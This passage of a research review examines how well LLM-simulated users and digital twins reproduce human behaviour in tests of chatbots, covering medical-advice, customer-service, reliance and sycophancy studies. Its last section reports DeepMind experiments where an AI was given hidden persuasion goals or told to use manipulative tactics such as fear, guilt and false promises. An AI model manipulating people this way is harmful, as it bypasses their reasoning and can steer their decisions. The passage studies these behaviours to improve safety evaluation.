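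One of the five treatments had no detectable effect on people. The demographic twins showed a statistically significant effect, and the twins built only from survey answers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The twins built from interviews, with or without survey answers, correctly showed no effect. A developer who relied on demographic or survey-only twins could have reported a harm or benefit not found in people.

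*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* shows how much the size of an effect can depend on the model used. Its 522 participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines, and the other also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on their accuracy. Three language models then stood in for the same participants and rated the same headlines.

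| | Share of variation due to the labels (partial η²) | Gap between ratings of own side's and other side's headlines |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 | 0.001 | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.168 | about 0 |

All three models got the direction of the labels' effect right, but by this measure Llama 3.2 overstated the effect more than fiftyfold. It also showed no sign of the political bias that was clear in people. Llama 3.2 is a very small model, and the much larger GPT-5.2 came close to the human results. But better models don't necessarily solve the problem, since the fivefold inflation in Park and colleagues' experiments came from Claude Opus 5.5, a more recent model than GPT-5.2.

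The headline study also cites replications of dozens of psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions (treatment effects that differ between people or situations). For example, a chatbot's soothing tone might calm most users harmlessly but persuade the few who are having a heart attack to stay at home, and a simulation that reproduced only the main effect would miss that harm.

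Field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, are a harder test. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that an automated system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments, drawn from well-known economics papers, with 78% accuracy. The system was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the papers were already published, the model's training data may have included some of the results.

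### Memorised studies

Memorisation doesn't explain Hewitt and colleagues' success, because the correlation was 0.90 when they checked their unpublished experiments separately. But an unpublished survey experiment can closely resemble hundreds of published ones, so the result may not extend to a chatbot with a new kind of memory or voice, which may not resemble anything in the literature.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that testing a model on studies it was trained on can overstate how well it matches people. They examined a language model that other researchers had trained on the human answers from 170 social science studies. In those studies, the model explained 7.6% of the differences between people who had answered the same question, about five times the 1.5% explained by GPT-4o mini, which had no such training. In 40 new studies, the trained model explained 0.7%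 and GPT-4o mini explained 1.8%.

This test involved deliberately training a model on human answers, which probably affects it more than a journal article in a large body of training text would. But the test still gives developers a practical reason to hold back whole studies when they check a simulation, because holding back only some participants from a study the model has already learned from would make the check much too easy.

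### High scores without knowing anyone

A simulation can score well across a whole survey without distinguishing between the people who took it. For example, three people might rate their agreement with four statements on a scale from 0 to 100, while the simulation gives all three the same rating on each statement.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cal | Simulated answer for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
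| I trust my doctor | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| I would go to hospital with chest pain | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| I trust chatbots about my health | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| I would pay for an ambulance | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Across the 12 pairs of answers, the correlation is 0.94 and the average error is under 7 points. But the simulation doesn't show that Ana is the least likely to go to hospital or that Cal trusts chatbots most. It captures only that people agree with some statements more than others. The correlation is high mainly because these differences between statements are large.

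Ahn and colleagues measure how well a simulation captures differences between individuals by subtracting each question's human average from both the real and the simulated answers. In the table, Ana's real answer of 50 for going to hospital becomes −10, and her simulated answer of 60 becomes 0. The simulation would get credit only if its adjusted answers were something like −10 for Ana and +10 for Ben.

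Ahn and colleagues applied this method to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tested digital twins in 19 new studies. Each twin's description came from a real person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions on topics such as personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. Across 133 questions, the average simulated answer and the average human answer had a correlation of 0.77. But after subtracting the question averages, the best twins explained only 4.4% of the differences between people. This figure fell almost to zero when Ahn and colleagues randomly swapped the twins' answers between participants, so the twins' answers did contain some information about the specific people they were based on.

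With the same model, richer descriptions raised the share only a little, from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. A simple statistical model reached 9.0% from the same records, although it also used other participants' answers to the question. The records must therefore contain information about individuals that the language model didn't use.

People's answers fluctuate, and no simulation could predict the random part. Ahn and colleagues estimated the size of that part from an earlier survey in which people from the same pool answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation around the question averages persisted, while twins in that survey predicted about 5%, so most of what the twins missed was stable. Most of this stable part was particular to the question, like Ana's reluctance to go to hospital despite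 her trust in doctors, and very little was a general tendency to answer high or low.

A simulation can have all these problems and still get a high score. In that earlier survey, the twins were 89% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored 93% on the same measure. The average also beat the simulation in the other three datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, including the GPT-3 answers that Argyle and colleagues had used to introduce algorithmic fidelity.

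The mega-study's twins faced different tasks from Park and colleagues' twins, which may explain the apparent conflict between their results. Park and colleagues' most detailed twins had interviews and other answers from the same survey, and they ran on a newer model. The mega-study's twins often had to predict answers on topics far from anything in their records. Ahn and colleagues saw the same contrast within a single dataset. The twins recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences between people on ten questions about policy support, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. To predict who would ignore chest pain, a developer may learn more from a few questions about how people have handled past symptoms than from a long life story.

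A developer can estimate an average treatment effect without distinguishing Ana from Cal. But in the mega-study, even the simulated averages were off by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as much as the 10-point effect in the chest-pain experiment. Unless the error was about equal in both arms, it could hide a 10-point effect or double it.

### Too little variation

Simulated respondents usually differ from each other less than people do, which is called *variance collapse*. In three of the four datasets in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, the standard deviation of simulated answers to a typical question was 49% to 63% of the human one. In the fourth, GPT-3's election answers varied almost as much as people's.

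Suchecki and Florès (2026) offer an explanation in *Answering the persona, not the person*, which compared 14,000 simulated respondents with the European Social Survey participants they were based on. The answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for someone with the same profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. The model seems to give the most reasonable guess it can from a short profile.

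Variance collapse, where simulated answers vary less than human ones, is a serious problem for harm evaluations because harm often happens to unusual people. Suppose people's trust in a chatbot follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and only people above 90 act on its most dangerous advice. That's about 23 people in 1,000. If the simulated respondents have the same average but a standard deviation only 63% as large, fewer than 1 in 1,000 score above 90, so the simulation misses nearly all the people at risk.

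Running the simulation repeatedly restores only some of the missing variation. Suchecki and Florès found that repeated runs added variation equal to only 12% of the human differences that profiles leave unexplained. Further training can widen the spread of answers. In the mega-study, training a model on participants' earlier answers increased the spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the model's question averages became less accurate. It also became worse at predicting who would give unusual answers to a particular question, capturing less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people as before.

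An easier remedy is to ask the model for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tried both methods in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using four models and questions from the General Social Survey. They measured the distance between the simulated and human distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distances were 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave probabilities. Asking for probabilities can give a developer a better estimate of how many people hold an unusual view, but not of who those people are.

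### Caricatures of groups

Critics have said that language models *flatten* groups and that they exaggerate the differences between them. Both can be true, because flattening usually means that members of the same group sound too much alike. For example, if two equally large groups have average answers of 40 and 60, with a standard deviation of 30 within each, group membership explains 10% of the variation in answers. If a simulation gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation within each group to 10, membership explains 50%, which makes identity seem to matter five times as much.

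Chen, Zhu and Zheng found this pattern and also found that the gaps between group averages were two to four times too large. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. This is an extreme case, and the typical exaggeration in the American data was between 3 and 10 percentage points. Larger models were no better than smaller ones. When the researchers used the simulated answers to pick the group that held a view most strongly, they picked the wrong group at least half the time.

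In 2025, Angelina Wang and colleagues gave two reasons for such distortions. Outsiders wrote much of the training text about a group, so a model asked to speak as a blind person may repeat what sighted people imagine about blindness. Training also rewards likely answers, which favours the most common view within a group over the range of views its members hold.

Simulated respondents' errors in representing groups vary by topic and by group. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Another part of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), notes that the simulations tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to present some answers as nearly universal.

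Richer information about each person can reduce these errors. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points with demographics alone to 2.7 with interviews and survey answers, and the gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6. The remaining gaps were no larger than the differences in how consistently people in these groups answered the same questions on two occasions. But few developers will interview a thousand people for two hours each before testing a chatbot, and most simulated users still start from a short description much like a demographic profile.

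With such descriptions, a developer may be better off ignoring group identity. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than using the survey's average for every group. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, so no single correction would fix both. On specific questions, they erased real differences in people's access to services. In the chest-pain test, a simulated patient on a low income might therefore get to hospital as easily as anyone else.

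## Do simulated users get the same results from an AI system as people do?

Unlike a survey respondent, who only has to answer the question, a simulated user has to decide what to mention first, what to leave out, when to object and when to stop. Each choice changes the chatbot's next reply. Researchers can find out how much these choices matter by giving people and simulated users the same AI system and tasks. The fullest such comparison is about medical advice.

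### The Oxford trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The 1,298 participants, all UK residents, each imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

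The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. They then had a language model play the patient. It read the scenario, asked one of the three chatbots for help and answered the same two questions as the participants. They ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for 300 simulated conversations in total.

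| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Simulated patients named a relevant condition almost twice as often as people did, though the simulation was still closer to the human result than the models' own scores were.

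In the real conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16, the person's first message gave only part of the information the chatbot needed. Only 7 of those 16 people added more later. People also failed to use much of what the chatbots told them. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were barely more accurate. The simulated patients chose a course of action about as accurately as the models did alone, which suggests that the model playing the patient was largely solving the case itself.

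The simulated patients also agreed with each other far too much. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. If half of all patients in a scenario chose correctly, ten picked at random would all be right or all be wrong only about once in 500 tries. The simulated patients had no individual personas, which probably increased their agreement, but the real participants also read identical scenarios and still made different choices.

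Bean and colleagues ran a regression for each chatbot to test whether the simulation at least showed which scenarios people find hardest. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better in one scenario than in another, real people also did 10 points better.

| Chatbot | Slope for course of action | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
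| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The low slopes for course of action result partly from the all-or-nothing scores, which exaggerate the differences between scenarios. Calibration could correct for that, but it couldn't fix the scores for naming conditions, because they had no visible relation to the human scores. However, each slope is based on only ten scenarios, so a weak relation could have gone undetected.

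Exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do with the models. The team took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For nearly every scenario, the models scored higher on these questions than people did with the same models, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

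The trial's most worrying result came from its control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The simulation couldn't have shown that people did better without the AI, because it had no control arm. The odds ratio implies that under half of the real control group named a relevant condition, compared with 60.7% of the simulated patients. A developer who compared those two groups would have concluded that the chatbots helped, when they had made people worse at this task. A simulated control arm would have been hard to build, since a language model playing a patient without a chatbot still has its own medical knowledge.

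The chatbots did not measurably change what people chose to do, which bears more directly on harm than whether they named the right condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were. None of the participants was ill, and the trial ran from August to October 2024, with models that are now far out of date. Current models would probably do better on their own and might ask better questions. We can't tell from the trial whether current simulated patients would be more like people.

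### Customer service

Two teams compared people with simulated users on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In each task, a customer asks an AI agent to do something such as return an air purifier or change a flight. Software then checks whether the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's or airline's database.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested the same agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise an agent's measured success rate by almost 9 percentage points by changing only the simulated customer.

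They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. Each task had already been run five times with a simulated customer, and they chose three tasks that had never succeeded, three that had succeeded once, and so on up to three that had always succeeded. The simulated success rate on these tasks was therefore 50%. The rate with people in the United States was fairly close, at 45.2%, but the differences were much larger at particular levels of difficulty. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had never succeeded, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time.

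Simulated users matched real people less closely for some groups than for others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between simulated and human success, averaged across difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate was also lower with the second group, at 39.4% compared with 50.6% for the first. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya. Most of the groups had only about 40 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

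*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. It recruited 451 people in the United States to do all 165 retail and airline tasks, with three people per task, and tested 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. It did worse with four small models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to those models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

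Zhou and colleagues say that simulated users create an "easy mode" that makes agents look better than they are. Seshadri and colleagues say this happens on moderately difficult tasks, but that simulated users make agents look worse than they are on the hardest ones. Both findings can be true, because the average score across all tasks can be too high even if scores on some tasks are too low. The teams also used different agents, tasks and groups of people.

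Part of the underestimate on the hardest tasks may come from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. If an agent usually succeeds on a task one time in four, it has about a 24% chance of failing five times in a row. The task would then count as one of the hardest, and people would seem to do surprisingly well on it even if the simulated customers were perfect. This selection effect can't explain the overestimate at the 60% level, because those tasks weren't extreme, though there were only three of them.

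A developer therefore can't correct a simulated success rate by subtracting a fixed number of points, or assume that the simulation's errors will overstate the danger. If simulated patients made a chatbot look too dangerous in the hardest cases and too safe in ordinary ones, the developer might work on the hardest cases and miss failures in the ordinary ones.

Some simulators got success rates nearly right. Zhou and colleagues calculated a similar average gap across levels of difficulty, which was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. But the software's rating is also a proxy for what happened to the customer. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures to be successes, and a third of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. A developer could therefore match the human success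 rate exactly in simulation and still be unsure whether customers got what they needed.

### Relying on an answer

A chatbot's wrong answer does more harm if people act on it without checking. *Rel-A.I.*, a 2025 experiment by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, measured how readily people do this. They showed 50 people the start of an AI system's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and asked whether they would use the answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, from college mathematics to law, and the openings expressed strong, moderate or weak confidence.

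In October 2026, Wang and Hu repeated the experiment with language models in place of people (*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*). They compared the models with the published human results on the reliance rate and on how much that rate differed between subject areas when the AI's wording was equally confident. For example, when the AI sounded certain, people relied on it 90.1% of the time in mathematics and 83.3% in law, a difference of 6.8 percentage points.

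| Prediction | Average error in the difference between subjects |
|---|---|
| Best simulation (Mistral Small) | 8.3 points |
| Assuming no difference between subjects | 4.6 points |
| Repeating the experiment with people | 3.5 points |

The best simulation was thus less accurate than simply assuming that the subject makes no difference. Every response from another model, Qwen 0.5B, was that it would look up the answer. Because this implies no difference between subjects, its error was also 4.6 points, lower than Mistral Small's, even though its responses contained no information about people.

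The simulations did better on the much larger effect of confident wording. People relied on the AI about 87% of the time when it sounded certain and 9% when it sounded unsure, a difference of 77 points. With Mistral Small, the difference was in the same direction but only 32 points. A developer could have learned from that simulation that confident wording increases reliance, but not by how much, or whether the subject also affects reliance.

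All the models are open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how current frontier models would perform. The human comparison is also limited, because the original researchers published only averages and Wang and Hu had to guess which wording went with which question. The figure of 3.5 points for a repeat with people is calculated from the published averages, because nobody has repeated the experiment. The calculation assumes that one person's answers are independent of each other, which they probably aren't.

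### How simulated users behave differently

Simulated users are too cooperative. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 49% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer contained a politeness marker such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of people's. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, one person wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations with known purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulation was least accurate for people who decided not to buy.

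Simulated users' patience can hide harm in a test because they don't tire of answering questions. If a health chatbot asks four questions before it recommends an ambulance, a real patient may give up after two and miss the recommendation.

Simulated users also give more complete information than people do. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight. The simulated user's prompt contains its whole story, in words that a language model handles well. A real patient with chest pain may not know that the pain in his arm is relevant. The simulated user can be scripted to leave that out, but, as with scripted fatigue, only data on real patients can show how often it should.

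This difference also changes which faults a developer finds. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. In most of the conversations with people that failed, the customer had misunderstood something or carried out only part of the task. A developer who used only the simulation would spend too much time correcting the agent's mistakes and too little making it robust to customers' mistakes.

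Simulated users also vary too little, as simulated respondents do. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI models, then had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. Simulated users often chose stock policy topics such as universal basic income or remote work, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated conversations were more alike than real ones in every category the researchers tried, especially conversations about emotional wellbeing.

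### Reacting to the chatbot

A developer comparing two chatbots mainly needs simulated users to react to changes in the chatbot as real users would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this with recent models and real ChatGPT conversations. Huang selected replies in which the AI either disagreed or explicitly agreed with an opinion the user had stated. A simulator then wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real user's message.

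| | Pushed back after disagreement | Pushed back after agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 20 points |

Luna missed the effect of disagreement, pushing back just as often when the AI agreed with it as when it disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back far too often in both cases, but its reaction to disagreement was in the right direction. Its result comes from only about 200 conversations, so the difference between its reaction and real users' could be chance. Luna and Opus resemble Simulations A and B of the chest-pain experiment, respectively.

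Luna, a simulated user, reacted mainly to whether the AI was right. When the AI agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, the user argued that, from an outside observer's perspective, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the AI agreed. The real user then repeated the claim, whereas Luna, playing the same user, explained why the argument was wrong.

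For a safety test, the most serious difference may be that a simulated user can draw on knowledge the real person lacks. Suppose a bus driver says his chest pain is a pulled muscle and the chatbot agrees. The real driver is relieved and goes back to work. A simulated driver may instead ask whether it could be his heart. If the chatbot then corrects itself, the test records a safe conversation.

Huang's comparison isn't an experiment, because it didn't randomize whether the AI systems agreed or disagreed. It also used language models to judge whether the AI was right and whether the user had pushed back, and with a different judge, the gap between Luna and real users almost disappeared. The variation between simulators is still a good reason for developers to test the one they plan to use.

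Errors in how simulated users react can also build up over a conversation. Kirk and colleagues measured sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in both the user's and the AI's messages. In conversations with people, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to precede a more sycophantic reply from the other. When the user was simulated, a more sycophantic user message tended to precede a less sycophantic AI reply. A developer looking for sycophancy that grows gradually on both sides could therefore miss it in simulation, even though the simulated users were more sycophantic than people from the start.

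### Ranking AI systems

Simulated users have been more successful at predicting which AI system people will like best. PRISM-X compared four systems: a standard model, a version that received information about the user in its prompt, and two versions trained on people's preferences. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the four systems in the same order as people did, and the correlation between the two sets of overall scores was 0.98.

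That correlation comes from only four systems, and the simulation was much worse at predicting individuals. It picked a person's favourite system 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. People's own rankings and separate ratings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulated users also favoured whichever system came first in their prompt, choosing it 44.9% of the time and the last one only 7.2%. This bias didn't ruin the overall ranking because the researchers had shuffled the systems, so each benefited equally from coming first. If one system had always come first, it would probably have won regardless of its quality.

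*SimulatorArena* (2025) also reports encouraging results, based on 909 conversations in which people used AI systems for maths tutoring or writing documents. When the simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of the AI correlated with people's at about 0.7 on both tasks. However, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports large differences between people and GPT-4o in an experiment on how well algorithms learn a user's writing preferences. One reason was that people settled for text that was good enough.

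Preference rankings help in choosing between products, but they are weak evidence about harm. The two versions that people preferred in PRISM-X were also more sycophantic and did more to build a relationship with the user. A simulation that predicted this ranking perfectly would rank systems higher when they had traits that may harm people over time.

### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

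Telling the model that simulates users to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration on 50 tasks. Politeness markers fell from 44% of its messages to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. Seshadri and colleagues instructed simulated users to be less polite, which brought their success rates closer to human ones for some of the groups with the worst fit.

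Showing the model real examples can improve its manner without improving its reactions. When Huang gave Luna real users' replies from similar conversations, it pushed back about as often as before, both when the AI agreed with the user and when it disagreed. Telling Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the AI agreed, brought the difference between those two rates close to that of real users. But Luna still disputed false statements about as often when the AI was challenging the user, so it may only have been following the instruction to react to agreement.

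Further training is another option, but the results depend on the data. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua trained one model on 10,000 replies that language models wrote to Reddit posts, and another on about 10,000 replies that people wrote. The first model's score rose steadily during training, while the second's barely moved. Language models tended to agree or disagree with a post for similar reasons, whereas people also mocked it, got upset or changed the question. A developer who trains and tests a simulated user on artificial conversations could therefore see its score rise steadily even if it isn't getting better at imitating people.

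*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the most informative attempt so far. It collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Without telling participants, the researchers randomly assigned about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant that misread requests and went off topic. People reported more frustration and less satisfaction with the bad assistant. Because the assignment was random, these differences can be attributed to the assistant, and researchers can check whether simulated users show the same effect.

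The researchers tested three kinds of simulated shopper. The first had only written instructions, the second also saw the three most similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was trained on the human conversations. To see whether the simulators could respond realistically to an assistant that wasn't in their data, the researchers gave the second and third kinds data only from the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. Both became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The shopper with only instructions adapted far less. In *ConvApparel*, a summary for general readers, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe it as "unnaturally polite and patient".

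All of the simulators were easy to tell apart from people. A model trained to spot simulated conversations was right 99% of the time, and even a simple program that compared words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. Two of the simulators still reacted to the bad assistant in roughly the right way.

The researchers had a language model rate the simulators' frustration from transcripts, so they also checked how well it could tell what real shoppers had felt. Its ratings were only weakly related to the shoppers' own (a rank correlation of about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human readers did no better, and they agreed much more closely with the language model than with the shoppers. Even a perfectly realistic transcript can therefore leave out much of what the user experienced.

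The bad assistant in Google's test also had faults that shoppers could notice. The test shows that simulated users with human data can learn to be annoyed by poor service. But if a health chatbot agrees with a frightened man that his chest pain is nothing serious, he may feel well served. No one has yet shown that a simulator trained on satisfied customers would react as he does.

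## Can simulated users show how far an AI influences people?

An AI can influence people in harmful ways and still leave them satisfied, so testers can't rely on frustration or complaints to find the problem. They can instead count the AI's attempts at manipulation in the transcripts, or ask users what they believe before and after the conversation. Google DeepMind did both with real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In the paper, *propensity* is the rate at which a model uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy* is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change.

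### Attempts and results

Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and rated it again. A randomly chosen third learned from cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model for at least five turns. In half of these conversations, the model had a hidden goal of winning the person over to one side, but also an instruction not to deceive them or invent facts. In the other half, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics.

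The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and making people doubt their own perception. To measure influence, they split participants by starting view. People who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side counted as influenced if they moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. People who leaned the other way had to cross the midpoint. Participants could then act on their view, for example by donating part of their payment to a campaign group.

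A language model graded the transcripts for tactics, but only in the public policy studies, where the team had checked its grading. These are the results for that domain:

| Source of information | Replies with a manipulative tactic | View strengthened | View reversed | Willing to sign a petition | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | | 47% | 31% | 34% | 12% |
| AI with a hidden goal | 8.8% | 55% | 46% | 39% | 15% |
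| AI told to manipulate | 30.3% | 56% | 49% | 40% | 15% |

The model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two versions of the AI. The studies could have missed a modest effect, since by a standard calculation the true difference could be as large as 6 percentage points for strengthened views and 10 for reversed ones. Even so, a developer who graded only the transcripts would have expected a much larger difference in influence than the participants showed.

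The comparison with the cards also suggests that transcript grading can miss some of an AI's influence. The share of views reversed was 14 percentage points higher with the AI that had only a hidden goal than with the cards, although fewer than one in ten of that AI's replies contained a tactic. A model that used none of the eight tactics might therefore still change many minds, probably with ordinary arguments. Akbulut and colleagues' measure of efficacy includes such changes, because it doesn't distinguish people who were tricked from people who were persuaded by a good reason.

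A total count also adds together tactics that may work differently. Participants were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, and less likely to in those where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations, and the model may have resorted to appeals to fear when someone was already resisting. No tactic was significantly associated with what participants did.

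### Other topics and other countries

In the other two domains, the instruction to manipulate sometimes did make the AI more effective. These are the shares of people who reversed their view:

| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The 14-point difference between the two versions of the AI in health is too large to attribute to chance. Across all three domains, the version told to manipulate did significantly better on 3 of 12 comparisons, all of them about beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't *consistently* predict efficacy, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are unrelated. Two versions of one model, with tactics counted in only one domain, are also far too few to estimate the kind of trial-level association required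 in medicine.

The AI's efficacy in health was low partly because it was compared with unusually persuasive cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the AI repetitive and unhelpful on this topic. Results differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US. A simulated user would have to reproduce such differences before a developer could use it to predict influence in a new market.

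The grading was uncertain in difficult cases. The language model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time on a set of borderline replies. Experts didn't agree much with the raters or the model on those replies, though they were somewhat closer to the model.

Transcript grading is still useful for measuring harm that doesn't depend on whether manipulation succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning, even if it fails. Grading a transcript measures this *process harm* almost directly, but it is only a proxy for *outcome harm*, such as a bad decision. The human studies were also a proxy for outcome harm, since the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious. In DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions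 that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

The DeepMind team also generated public policy conversations in which a language model played the participant. The AI used manipulative tactics in 22.3% of replies when it had only a hidden goal and in 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. Both rates were more than double those with people, but the order was the same and the ratio between them was similar (2.9, compared with 3.4 with people). A developer could have used the simulation to see that the instruction made the AI more manipulative, but not to estimate how often real users would encounter these tactics. The gap may not be due entirely to the simulated participants, because the researchers were free to prompt the AI more aggressively when no people were involved.

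### Simulated people who are easily persuaded

An AI's propensity to influence people depends on the AI, so a simulated user only has to keep the conversation going realistically enough to bring it out. To measure the AI's efficacy, the simulated user's stated views have to change when a person's would. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested this with messages encouraging people to live more sustainably.

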